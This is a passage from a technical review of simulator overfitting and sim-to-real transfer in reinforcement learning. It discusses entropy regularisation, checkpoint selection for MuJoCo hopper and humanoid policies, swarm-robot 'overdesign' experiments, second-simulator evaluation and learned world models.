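where p stands for the dynamics and α sets the price of entropy. PPO implementations, including some used on the hopper, often add a small bonus of this kind.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) illustrates the benefit of maximum-entropy training with a robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. The policy from standard training always takes the same route, so it fails when an obstacle blocks that route. The maximum-entropy policy uses many routes, some of which avoid the obstacle.

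They also prove a guarantee. Let an adversary replace the training dynamics p with the worst dynamics p̃ from a certain set. For an episode of T steps, with α = 1 and positive rewards,

min J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp( J(π; p, r̄) + log T ).

The size of the set depends on ε, a budget for changing the dynamics. With discrete actions, ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a more random policy has a larger minimum budget.

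The small bar over the r on the right-hand side is an important restriction. The guarantee for a reward r comes from training on a different, pessimistic reward,

r̄ = (1/T)·log r + H(s′ | s, a).

The second term is the randomness of the next state, which is hard to calculate unless that randomness is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward used in training.

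They also acknowledge that their set of dynamics is not a standard one. Oddly, their measure of change is not zero when the dynamics stay the same. With discrete states and actions, it is instead T times the logarithm of the number of possible pairs of action and next state. By their formula for ε, the original dynamics fit within the budget only if actions and next states are both completely random, so the budget does not define a safe distance around the simulator.

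The theorem gives a lower bound on performance. Falling entropy lowers this bound, but the policy's actual return in the target environment may not fall with it.

On a task of inserting a peg into a hole, Eysenbach and Levine moved the hole in the most harmful direction they could find. The standard and maximum-entropy policies both handled small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy policy handled shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither handled larger ones. In another test, they moved a puck during the episode, and only the policy trained with the largest entropy coefficient α withstood the larger displacements. A small entropy bonus may therefore do little to make a policy robust.

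A large entropy reward can also cause a policy to fail. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated quadrotor drone to follow a path with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular off-policy algorithm that rewards entropy. SAC learned quickly with simplified physics but always failed with a more realistic model, where PPO could succeed. At critical moments, only a narrow range of commands keeps the drone under control. The entropy reward can then steer the policy towards states where every action is equally poor, because acting randomly there is no worse than any other choice.

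### Beyond the grid worlds

Suau and colleagues designed their three worlds to expose policy confounding, and they leave open how far it occurs in realistic settings. The closest evidence from robotics is a relay test by Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*. They trained ten agents per algorithm on each of four MuJoCo robots, let one agent run for a while, then handed the robot to another mid-episode. The physics stayed the same, and the states at handover were manageable, since the agents that had produced them rarely fell when they carried on.

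| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, another PPO agent's states | SAC, own states | SAC, another SAC agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The figures are failure rates. Each humanoid agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture, which varied between agents. SAC did better, which Lan and colleagues tentatively credit to its entropy term, although its agents also ended up in small, separate regions of the state space. The four-legged ant is hard to tip over, so the handover did little harm.

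This narrowing matters for transfer because a heavier torso can push a hopper into postures that never came up in training. A modest error in the simulator may then reduce performance more than its size suggests. The policy's value estimates can also be wrong in those states because of the same narrow experience, which matters if training resumes in the target environment.

Lan and colleagues tested only finished agents. A PPO humanoid may fail from a posture that another agent reached because it forgot how to recover or because it never learned. An earlier checkpoint might help in the first case but not in the second. Only the T-Maze measurements, which were taken over time, show forgetting.

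Wider experience does help in some larger tasks. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues began each training episode with pure exploration, then trained the agent only on what followed. This improved scores on unseen layouts in Four Rooms (a larger grid world) and in a first-person 3D labyrinth. With PPO in Four Rooms, the test score improved while the training score got worse. Exploring more throughout training worked less well, apparently because the agent's value estimates were less accurate. An earlier version of the method, in *Explore-Go* (2024), had mixed results on Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games.

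Agents can also learn shortcuts from correlations built into a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested for shortcuts by running agents trained on 200 million frames of Atari games on easier versions of those games. Human players improved on 13 of 15 games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10. In Pong, agents had learned to locate the ball from the opponent's paddle, which follows it. The game's programming creates that correlation whatever the agent does, so it isn't policy confounding.

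Results for large pretrained models are mixed. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning in one domain makes language-model agents much better in that domain and often worse in others. Large robot models have done better. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), training in one simulator raised success there by 2.9 percentage points, and scores on other robot benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. *π_RL* (2025) reports gains that carried over to altered environments on two benchmarks but not to new tasks on a third.

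Both robot models had learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning began, and they may have kept skills from that stage that the later training never exercised. A hopper policy that starts from random weights has no earlier skills to keep.

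## Source and target scores over training in simulated locomotion

Ada and colleagues used two MuJoCo robots, the hopper and a humanoid, to measure how transfer changes during training. Each robot trained on its source task, the standard version that comes with the simulator. The researchers saved copies of the policy at fixed intervals and ran them zero-shot in altered environments.

The humanoid had three altered bodies. One was shorter, with a section of its waist missing, and one was taller, with an extra section. The third, the "delivery" humanoid, carried a box of 5 mass units in its right hand. The hand weighs 1.2 units and the whole body 40, so the box pulls the robot to one side. Other targets kept the standard body but multiplied ground friction by 3.5, or set gravity to 0.5, 1.5 or 1.75 times its normal value. The targets for the hopper used torso masses from 1 to 9 and a similar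 range of gravities.

*Generalization in Transfer Learning: Robust Control of Robot Locomotion* (Ada et al., *Robotica*, 2022) reports the mean and standard deviation of the return for each target over 32 copies of the environment with different random seeds. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. Each iteration covered 2,048 environment steps, so 1,500 iterations come to about 3.1 million steps.

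### Strict clipping

The researchers combined early stopping with strict clipping, their name for PPO with a much smaller clipping parameter ε. PPO in effect discards a sample while its action's probability is past the clipping limit, so lowering ε makes it discard more.

Suppose a good action has a 10% probability. In one iteration, PPO stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 11% with ε = 0.1, or 10.1% with ε = 0.01. If every iteration reached this limit exactly, doubling the probability would take 8 iterations at ε = 0.1 and 70 at ε = 0.01. Likewise, 1,200 iterations at 0.01 would allow about as much cumulative change as 125 iterations at 0.1.

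Real training does not always push the same action in the same direction, and an update from one sample can carry another past its clipping limit. Still, the arithmetic shows that how much a policy can change in one iteration depends heavily on ε. The hopper runs also differed in batch size, so the strictly clipped runs made 10 network updates per iteration and those with an adversary made 40. Measuring specialisation directly would require comparing what two checkpoints do in the same states.

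Ada and colleagues argue that strict clipping helps because it discards the samples that cause overfitting. But clipping depends only on how far an action's probability has moved, so it doesn't distinguish samples that help the policy learn to balance from samples that exploit the simulator's contact model.

### The humanoid

With ε = 0.01, the checkpoint from iteration 1,200 could walk in all three altered bodies. Return on the delivery body fell after that iteration. With ε = 0.1, every saved checkpoint failed on all three bodies, and the earlier checkpoints could not even keep the short and tall humanoids standing.

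The two runs seem to have learned different ways of walking. If strict clipping had only slowed training, some early checkpoint from the ε = 0.1 run should have resembled the successful one, but none did. It is less clear whether ε caused the difference. In the relay test by Lan and colleagues, PPO humanoids trained by the same method ended up with different postures, and a single lucky run could produce a contrast like this one. Ada and colleagues also list two learning rates and two batch sizes but don't say which of them each humanoid run used.

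Under high friction the contrast was just as large. The best checkpoint scored 8,283 ± 24 with ε = 0.01 and 1,078 ± 336 with ε = 0.1. The ε = 0.1 checkpoint came from iteration 300. The ε = 0.01 checkpoint came from iteration 1,500, the last of its run, so stopping the strictly clipped policy's training early would not have improved its score in this target.

The gravity tests are the most informative because they hold training constant. With ε = 0.025, the humanoid could run at half gravity using the last checkpoint. At 1.5 times normal gravity, which is equally far from the source gravity, it needed a much earlier checkpoint, and the researchers used the one from iteration 600. A likely reason is that a robot falls more slowly in low gravity and has more time to correct itself. No stopping rule based only on source return could have suited both targets, as in the earlier two-parameter calculation.

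The choice of run also affected performance at 1.75 times normal gravity. In one run, the researchers started with ε = 0.01 and gradually reduced both ε and the learning rate. After about 1,000 iterations, the humanoid had learned to move forward more carefully. The resulting policies did consistently well at 1.5 and 1.75 times normal gravity but poorly at half gravity and in the source, so choosing between runs by source return would have ruled this one out.

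### The hopper

For the hopper, Ada and colleagues re-examined *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), or RARL, in which one network learns to control the robot despite pushes from a second network trained to knock it off balance. The 2017 paper trained robots at their standard mass and tested them at other masses, where RARL policies did significantly better than the baseline.

Ada and colleagues found that RARL's results depended heavily on when training stopped. Policies from the last 150 iterations worked in the source and at hopper torso masses of 3 and 4, but were unstable at 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. Earlier checkpoints worked at masses from 1 to 6. With further training, the hopper therefore seems to have lost some of its ability to handle different masses while still doing well in the source. This pattern fits simulator overfitting much better than a poor final score alone would.

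Plain PPO with ε = 0.05 and no adversary also covered masses from 1 to 6, a wider range than the roughly 2.5 to 4.75 used in the original RARL tests, but only at the right checkpoint. Comparing two methods at an arbitrary iteration may therefore show only which one had trained too long. The comparison between plain PPO and the adversarial runs is also imperfect, because the adversarial runs used ε = 0.3.

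One RARL variant, ACC-RARL, averages the value estimates of the robot's network and the adversary's. Its checkpoint from iteration 175 hopped successfully across a wide range:

| Torso mass | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,921 | 12 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 6 |
| 3 | 3,196 | 6 |
| 4 | 3,253 | 4 |
| 5 | 3,279 | 3 |
| 6 | 3,259 | 221 |
| 7 | 2,792 | 768 |

The policy was trained at mass 3.5 but scores highest at mass 5. At mass 6 the mean score has hardly changed, but the spread has grown from 3 to 221, probably because a few episodes now end in a fall. The means alone don't show this problem until mass 7.

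No adversarial method worked at masses of 8 or 9 without an added reward for entropy. With that reward, the best variant scored 3,423 ± 5 at mass 8 and 3,283 ± 500 at mass 9, but returns fluctuated more between checkpoints.

### Does a more distant target need an earlier checkpoint?

Ada and colleagues report that the best checkpoints come earlier as the target moves away from the source, and they consider it highly probable that one could map target parameters to training iterations. At mass 6, plain PPO did best around iteration 395. For masses above 5, the best adversarial checkpoints lay between iterations 150 and 300, with a narrower range at mass 7. Raising the hopper's gravity had a similar effect.

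The checkpoint from iteration 175 worked at every mass from 1 to 7, so nearby targets did not require a later one. As targets got further from the source, fewer of the later checkpoints worked. This suggests that the range of usable checkpoints shrinks mainly from its late end, rather than the best iteration moving with the target. If so, one fairly early checkpoint can serve many targets, as long as the policy has already learned to hop.

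The entropy variant gives weaker support for a mapping. Its chosen checkpoints came from iteration 508 for masses 1 to 4, iteration 479 for masses 5 to 7, and iteration 463 for mass 8. Heavier masses had earlier checkpoints, which fits a mapping, but the earliest and latest are only 45 iterations apart. The checkpoint from iteration 479 also scored worse at mass 5 (2,704 ± 764) than at mass 7 (3,425 ± 3), even though mass 5 is closer to the source.

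Across the two robots, the pattern is less regular:

| Target | Training | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, half gravity | ε = 0.025 | Last one works |
| Humanoid, 1.5 times gravity | ε = 0.025 | 600 |
| Humanoid, 3.5 times friction | ε = 0.01 | 1,500, the last |
| Humanoid carrying a box | ε = 0.01 | 1,200, then a decline |
| Hopper, torso mass 6 | PPO, ε = 0.05 | About 395 |
| Hopper, torso masses 1 to 7 | ACC-RARL, ε = 0.3 | 175 |

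The distance between source and target environments has no common unit across these tests. Friction at 3.5 times the source value did not require an earlier checkpoint, but a box weighing an eighth of the humanoid's body did. The gravity tests show that the direction of the change also matters. A mapping from distance to checkpoint might work for one parameter changed in one direction, such as adding torso mass to a hopper, but these results give little reason to expect one that covers different kinds of change.

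More recent experiments confirm that the transfer gap widens as the training and test environments differ more, but they don't show when in training this happens. Qian and colleagues trained grid-world agents while replacing between 0 and 70% of their actions with random ones, then tested them with no actions replaced. The larger the mismatch, the more the agents' shortfall in deployment differed from their shortfall in training.

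Researchers can also reduce the distance between the simulator and the target. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) used a few trial runs on a hidden target system to correct the simulator's parameters before testing policies zero-shot. Over ten random seeds, target return rose sharply with the first few trials, and ten trials closed most of the gap, though the error in the estimated parameters never quite reached zero. When a few target measurements are available, correcting the simulator may help more than searching for an older checkpoint, but the experiment did not compare the two.

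### How much of this could be luck?

Ada and colleagues picked checkpoints by their target scores, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The table for iteration 175 allows a rough estimate of this effect. At mass 7, a standard deviation of 768 over 32 episodes gives a standard error of about 136. If 100 equally good checkpoints had that much noise, the highest-scoring one would look about 340 points better than it was. At mass 5, where the standard deviation is 3, the overestimate would be little more than one point.

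Choosing a checkpoint that scored well by luck therefore can't explain the results at masses 1 to 5 or the gap between 8,283 and 1,078 under high friction. Luck could affect which iteration is chosen for the hardest targets, where many checkpoints have similar means and large spreads. Choosing by target score also uses information that zero-shot transfer isn't supposed to use. The researchers suggest choosing by scores on "proxy validation" tasks that lie between the source and the target.

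A more serious weakness is that the 32 seeds repeat only the test. The ± 24 under high friction therefore describes only how one checkpoint's score varies between episodes. Ada and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated training runs, so a decline after iteration 1,200 could be a regular feature of training with ε = 0.01 or an accident of one run.

All the policies were also small networks trained with PPO, alone or with an adversary. The runs were short by current standards. In 2026, Singh and Makhabel trained a small walking robot with about 160 times as much simulated experience as the longest humanoid run discussed here.

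### A walker with twelve training runs

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) had earlier found a similar rise and fall, with more repeated training runs, in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO with ε = 0.2 on five MuJoCo robots for 4 million steps, or about 1,950 iterations. They trained 12 policies for each setting and tested each over 20 episodes per condition.

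They tested the policies under noise in their observations, actions and environment, and also with altered physics. For the two-legged walker, this meant changes in body mass, wind, friction and gravity. They measured robustness as the area under a curve of return against the size of the disturbance:

AUC(π) = Σ Δσ · η_σ(π),

where η_σ is the return at disturbance size σ and Δσ is the step from one size to the next. A policy can only get a high AUC by doing well over a range of disturbances.

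On the walker, training return and AUC rose together at first, but AUC later fell while the policy overfitted to its source. AUC does not show whether a policy got worse under all disturbances or only severe ones. At the end of training, the average return was 3,725 with no change in physics, 3,229 with moderate random changes and 2,462 with changes twice as large.

Zhao and colleagues published this comparison over time for the walker only. For all five robots, they correlated the training return of seven PPO variants with the variants' AUC. The correlation was negative in 18 of 20 combinations of robot and disturbance, and they conclude that picking methods by training return will often favour the least robust one. But only three of the 20 correlations are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which with seven methods requires a correlation stronger than about 0.75 in either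 direction. None of those three involves altered physics. Like the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, these correlations compare finished policies, not stages of one run.

In the same study, policy networks with 16 units per layer often transferred better than those with 64. This fits the idea that a larger network can fit more of the simulator's quirks, but both sizes are tiny, and no remedy worked on every robot and type of disturbance.

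### What the source curve measures

Errors in the source curve can falsely suggest simulator overfitting or hide it. Many papers plot this curve using returns from training episodes. For the walker, Zhao and colleagues report an average return of 3,129 during training, but about 3,700 when they tested the same kind of policy in the same undisturbed environment. The difference probably comes from the random exploration that PPO adds during training. As this randomness shrinks, training return can rise even if the gait has not improved.

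*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the true return of successive policies in several environments and found that it rose and fell during training. Estimates from fresh test episodes followed it closely, including the drops, while estimates from training data were less reliable because the policy had been trained on the same data.

*NFQ2.0* (2025) describes a late decline in performance with no change of environment. After about 200 episodes, the learning curve of a controller trained to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it there began to show spikes of poor performance. The paper calls this "eventual unlearning" and compares it to overfitting. Yet a policy trained offline on the recorded data from all 500 episodes was the most stable of those tested. The later data were evidently useful, and the decline probably came from how the controller kept updating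 itself as they came in.

This offers another explanation for declines like the delivery humanoid's. To rule it out, researchers would need to rerun each checkpoint in the source, with fresh episodes and no exploration noise. Ada and colleagues plot source return as learning curves, but they also report that the late RARL policies still worked in the source. The hopper is therefore their best evidence that the environment mattered.

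### Declines and gains in other settings

Target return also falls late in training in some studies where the simulator is a learned model. In *Neural Motion Simulator* (2025), the score of a running-robot policy trained only in such a model levelled off and then deteriorated. In *SINDy-RL* (2024), a controller for swinging up a pole became unstable near the upright position when training continued. Fitting a simpler formula to the overtrained network produced a stable controller, which suggests that the network still had the right general strategy but had some details wrong. This was a single illustrative case, tested from 15 slightly different starting positions.

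A policy can also transfer well after long source training. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, trained agents for 200 million steps on the basic versions of three Atari games and ran them on the games' built-in variants. On the basic timed version of Breakout, the transferred agents averaged 117 points, while agents trained on that version for the same number of steps averaged 72. The ball behaves the same way in both versions, but the timed version shows the time on screen instead of the score.

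On Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, an agent that made 33 crossings in normal traffic made only 0.4 at the next higher traffic density. An agent trained at that higher density made 26. Rusu and colleagues tested agents only after training had finished, so we can't tell whether the first agent lost the ability to cross in heavier traffic late in training or never had it.

Adding simulated data can keep improving a policy's fit to the target when the training data also include some from the target. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) trained policies to imitate demonstrations of a pushing task, some from the target and many more from a simulator. As the number of simulated demonstrations grew, prediction error in the target kept falling along a power law, but task performance levelled off, apparently because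 the simulated data had by then filled the gaps in the target data. The study varied the amount of data, not the length of training, and its policies learned by imitation. They also had target demonstrations throughout training, unlike the hopper and humanoid policies.

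## Training effort on physical robots and in a second simulator

The hopper and humanoid studies tested their policies in altered simulators, and the decline each reported may come from a single training run. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) used physical robots and 30 separate runs in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*. They evolved controllers for a robot swarm in simulation and tested them on the robots at four stages of evolution. Past a certain point, further evolution improved the swarm's performance in simulation but worsened it in reality, an effect they called overdesign.

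### Twenty robots and two black spots

The e-puck is a two-wheeled robot 7 cm across. It senses nearby obstacles, light and the shade of the floor, and it can detect other e-pucks up to 0.7 m away. In the experiment, twenty of them started at random positions in a walled arena of 4.91 m², with a grey floor and two black circles. They had four minutes to gather on one of the circles. The score was

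F = max(N_a, N_b) / 20,

where N_a and N_b are the numbers of robots on each circle at the end. Ten robots on each would score 0.5, and all twenty on the same one would score 1. The robots had no leader and either circle would do, so they had to settle on one between them.

Every robot ran a copy of the same neural network, which had 24 inputs, two outputs for the wheel speeds and 50 adjustable parameters. An evolutionary algorithm called EvoStick set the parameters in simulation. In each generation, it tested each of 100 networks ten times, kept the best 20 unchanged, and replaced the other 80 with mutated copies of those 20. Each run lasted 256 generations, or 256,000 simulated trials.

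Birattari and colleagues saved the best network from generations 4, 16, 64 and 256 of every run. They then tested each of these 120 networks once more in simulation and once on the robots. The new simulated trial was necessary because the best score out of 100 is probably partly luck. To limit human influence, software drove the robots to their starting positions and a camera system computed the score.

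Between generations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation but fell on the physical robots, as the networks overfit to the simulator. Both changes were significant at the 95% level in a paired Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences in score between the two networks from each run.

The statistics deserve some caution because the tests were one-sided and the researchers appear to have chosen this pair of generations after seeing the curves. The paper shows the averages only in a graph, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. Running one robot trial per network makes the results noisy but does not bias them toward either generation. Each checkpoint is at four times the generation number of the one before, so the best generation for the real robots could be well before or well after 64.

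Birattari and colleagues call the results preliminary because they cover one design method and one task. They recommend checking whether the final evolved controller is the best one on the robots, and suggest that some form of early stopping could help.

### Why evolution is relevant to reinforcement learning

The argument that optimisation favours positive simulator errors applies to any method that chooses policies by their source return, including PPO. It also applies to EvoStick, which keeps the networks with the highest simulated scores, although it does not compute gradients or estimate the value of actions.

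The experiment also shows that overfitting can occur without several of the possible causes discussed in earlier sections. EvoStick has no clipping parameter, advantage normalisation or replay buffer. Overdesign also occurred with a network of only 50 parameters, whereas the hopper policies had more than 4,000 weights between their two hidden layers alone.

The results are much weaker evidence about timing. A mutation changes a network at random, whereas a PPO update moves it in a direction estimated from data, so 64 generations cannot be converted into a number of PPO iterations. The two methods may also find a simulator's flaws in a different order.

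A similar pattern occurs without robots. Birattari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Birattari tuned a search algorithm on one instance of the quadratic assignment problem, a standard optimisation puzzle, and tested it on another. Neither instance was a simplified model of the other. With more tuning, the best solution kept improving on the first instance but eventually began to worsen on the second.

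### Controller complexity

Birattari and colleagues designed the swarm experiment to test a parallel with supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. Suppose that a network f̂ learns a function f from a randomly drawn training set. Leaving out noise in the answers, its expected squared error at a point x is

E[ (f̂(x) − f(x))² ] = ( E[f̂(x)] − f(x) )² + Var[ f̂(x) ].

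The first term is the squared bias, where the bias is the error that would remain after averaging the network's answers over many training sets. The variance measures how much the network's answer depends on which training set it was trained on. A small network typically has high bias and low variance, and a large one the reverse, so the total error tends to fall and then rise as the network grows.

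Training effort can produce the same curve at a fixed network size. Past some optimum, unknown in advance, the error keeps falling on the training examples but rises on new ones. Overdesign would be the equivalent for controllers. If the parallel holds, a simpler controller should also do worse in simulation and better on the robots. Roli, Ligot and Birattari (2019), in *Complexity Measures*, accept this reading and argue that complex control software puts a design method at risk of overfitting its simulator.

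The parallel is only an analogy, because the formula averages over random training sets, while the swarm researchers trained in one simulator that they had built to resemble the robots. Arumugam and colleagues' bound on planner overfitting is a closer match because it concerns the errors of one given simulator.

Most of the evidence on complexity comes from a family of design methods called AutoMoDe. These methods build a controller from a small set of ready-made behaviours, such as "move towards the light" or "stop", and conditions for switching between them, such as "the floor is black". The resulting controller is called a probabilistic finite-state machine. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca and Birattari, 2016) reviews the early tests, all with twenty e-puck robots. The first version, Vanilla, outperformed a standard evolutionary method on two tasks. Its successor, Chocolate,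 outperformed both Vanilla and human designers on five tasks.

### Neural networks that barely beat a random walk

The largest physical comparison is by Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. They compared nine ways of evolving neural networks, including EvoStick and several much more advanced algorithms, with Chocolate. The control was a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns for a random time. Each method produced ten controllers for each of five missions, including foraging and gathering in a shelter, with a budget of 200,000 simulated trials per controller.

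In simulation, the evolved networks generally did about as well as Chocolate, and sometimes better. On the robots, they did significantly worse than Chocolate and only slightly better than the random walk. The small differences between the nine methods in simulation also disappeared. Every method had trained with simulated noise and random starting conditions, but these precautions did not prevent the drop in performance.

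The random walk scored about the same in simulation and reality, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate for behaviour that nobody had optimised in it. The evolved controllers, however, relied on its inaccuracies. Simulated robots slid past each other and along the walls, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. Simulated robots were also identical, and some networks made them circle in an orderly way that real e-pucks could not sustain because their sensors and motors differed slightly from robot to robot. Both problems got worse where robots crowded together, which may help explain the 2016 result, since that task was to gather on a small spot.

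Hasselmann and colleagues attribute Chocolate's success to its small design space. But Chocolate also used a different search algorithm, and people wrote its modules. Kuckling (2023) points out in the review *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* that modules can carry prior knowledge of the task and that designers can test in advance how well each one transfers. A module that makes a robot drive towards a light may work on real robots because someone wrote it sensibly, however complex the whole controller is.

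Comparing the neural networks with each other is a cleaner test of the complexity theory. Some had no hidden layer and 50 weights, while others had a hidden layer and about 350 weights, counting the connections described in the paper. The larger networks were not noticeably worse on the robots. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because all the networks performed close to a random walk and had little room to do worse.

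The study tested only finished controllers, so it does not show how controllers evolved for fewer generations would have performed. If EvoStick again tried each network ten times, its budget allowed 200 generations. In the 2016 task, real performance was lower at generation 256 than at 64, but nobody knows when the decline began. It is therefore unclear whether overdesign contributed to the neural networks' poor performance.

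### A second simulator in place of reality

Tests on twenty robots are slow, so as a substitute, researchers in the same group evaluate a controller in a second simulator that they did not use to design it. They call this simulator a pseudo-reality. It can reproduce both the drop in performance seen on robots and rank inversion, where controller A beats controller B in one environment and loses to it in the other.

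Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, checked how well this works with 1,021 controllers that earlier studies had already tried on e-pucks. The controllers came from 18 design methods and covered 45 missions, and all the automatic methods had used the same simulator. The second simulator was a variant of it with different settings. For each controller they calculated

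error = ( (predicted score − real score) / real score )².

An error of 1 therefore means, for example, that the prediction was twice the real score. The median errors were:

| Type of controller | Predicted by the design simulator | Predicted by the second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved neural networks | Almost 26 | 1 |
| Assembled from modules | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Designed by people | 0.08 | 0.06 |

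For a neural network, an error of 26 means a predicted score about six times the real one. The second simulator was far more accurate for these networks, but it made almost no difference for the other two groups.

Ligot and Birattari tested whether the second simulator was simply more realistic, which could explain the result, by designing new controllers in each simulator for two missions and running all 80 on the robots. The table gives the average share of the simulated score lost on the robots, with 95% confidence intervals.

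| Design method | Designed in the original simulator | Designed in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | 81% (74–88%) | 86% (80–92%) |
| Chocolate | 29% (20–38%) | 25% (13–37%) |

Designing controllers in the second simulator did not help. That simulator had predicted real scores better because the earlier controllers had not been optimised in it and so had not come to exploit its errors. It lost this advantage once EvoStick optimised controllers in it. This is some of the clearest evidence that optimising in a particular simulator inflates the scores measured there, even when that simulator is no less realistic than the alternative.

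A less inflated score does not necessarily help with choosing a controller. Ligot and Birattari also measured how often each simulator correctly predicted which of two controllers would do better on the robots. Over 43,520 pairs, the design simulator was right 47% of the time and the second simulator 54%. The second simulator was right 67% of the time when the controllers came from different families, such as a neural network and a modular controller, but only 46% of the time when they came from the same family. Checkpoints from one training run are at least as similar as controllers from the same family, so ranking them with a second simulator may be just as hard.

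They also evaluated controllers in simulators with randomly drawn settings. The distance between a simulator's settings and the original ones had almost no correlation with how well it predicted real performance. Taking the median score across several random simulators helped, but the benefit stopped growing at about 30 to 50 simulators.

### Has anyone repeated the overdesign experiment?

The 2016 experiment appears to be the only evidence of overdesign on robots. Roli and colleagues state overdesign as a general fact but cite only that experiment. Hasselmann and colleagues cite it as a sign that early stopping has potential, but say that a reliable method needs further research. In 2022, Ligot and Birattari still listed early stopping guided by a second simulator as an idea for future work. Birattari co-wrote all three papers, so the finding also lacks independent confirmation.

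The later studies support the broader claim that optimised controllers overfit their simulator. Ligot (2023) concludes in his doctoral thesis that the reality gap is a generalisation problem like the one in machine learning. But a large reality gap at the end of training does not show that real performance ever fell.

The effort required is one obstacle to repeating the 2016 experiment, which took 7.68 million simulated trials of four minutes each, or 58 years of simulated time, followed by eight hours of trials with twenty robots. A repeat in a second simulator would need no physical robots. Researchers could save networks from many generations, run them on several tasks and see when the scores start to fall. This could show whether the decline is common or specific to the task of gathering on black spots, though it would not settle what happens in reality.

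### A humanoid on one leg

In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did score many checkpoints from one training run in a second simulator, and they found a different pattern. They trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, to balance on one leg in a range of poses. They used a variant of SAC and trained in the IsaacSim simulator for 400,000 iterations with 8,192 simulated robots. During training, they varied friction, the centre of mass and the masses of the body parts, pushed the robot at random, and added noise to its sensor readings.

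Zhou and colleagues then scored the checkpoints in MuJoCo. Each trial follows a reference motion of about five seconds, in which the robot lifts one foot, holds the pose for roughly 3.3 seconds and puts the foot down. A hold is clean only if the supporting foot never hops, the raised foot never touches the ground too soon, and the robot neither falls nor strays far from the reference motion. To choose a checkpoint, they used 90 motions that were not in the training set, with ten random seeds and realistic sensor errors. They kept another 90 motions for the final test, so luck on the first set could not inflate the reported result.

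Training reward levelled off once the policy had learned to follow the motions. Across checkpoints, reward was essentially uncorrelated with the rate of clean holds in MuJoCo, which varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints. The best checkpoint came from step 262,000, about two thirds of the way through training, and did not have the highest reward. On the final test, it held 89 of the 90 poses cleanly without sensor noise, and its clean-hold rate with noise was 61.8%.

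Zhou and colleagues describe scatter and report no steady decline after step 262,000, so the fact that a checkpoint from the middle of training beat the last one does not by itself show overdesign. If success rates jump up and down throughout training, the best of several hundred checkpoints will usually come from before the end, even without a downward trend. Stopping anywhere near the peak gives a good policy if the decline is steady, but with scatter, a run that stopped slightly earlier or later could end on a bad checkpoint. The only remedy then is to test many checkpoints (a later section covers ways to do this).

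With 90 motions and ten seeds, a success rate near 60% has a standard error between about 1.6 percentage points, if all 900 trials are independent, and 5 points, if the ten seeds add no information. Much wider swings between neighbouring checkpoints are therefore probably due to real differences between the policies rather than chance in the tests.

It is less clear that the change of simulator caused them. The training reward combines tracking accuracy, balance margins and penalties for jerky movement, whereas a clean hold either succeeds or fails. A policy whose raised foot brushes the floor for an instant fails the hold but perhaps loses very little reward. Counting clean holds in IsaacSim too would show how much of the mismatch comes from the measure rather than the physics. The low correlation is also partly due to the plateau, because small differences in reward can't predict much when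 nearly all checkpoints have a similar reward. A checkpoint from the start of training would presumably have both a low reward and poor balance.

The results come from a single training run, and the evidence from the real robot is qualitative. Zhou and colleagues ran the chosen checkpoint on a physical G1 and show six examples of it balancing on one leg, with a safety tether that gave no support during the trials. This demonstrates that the policy can transfer. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the last checkpoint or the one with the highest reward would have done worse on the robot. The swarm results give some reason to doubt that either would have, because a second simulator was poor at ranking similar controllers in that work.

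## Policies trained inside learned simulators

The simulators in the swarm, hopper and humanoid studies used hand-written physics, but a simulator can also be learned from data. A world model is a network that learns from recorded experience to predict what follows an action, and a policy can train on its predictions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that such a simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them, because a policy can exploit the simulator's errors.

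Training starts from a recorded state. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, the policy acts on that prediction, and so on until the episode ends. Researchers call these generated episodes imagined rollouts.

### Why a fixed world model becomes less reliable

A physics simulator applies the same formulas everywhere, but a learned world model is accurate mainly in situations covered by its training data. An earlier policy collected that data, and as training changes the policy, it can reach situations where the model is less accurate.

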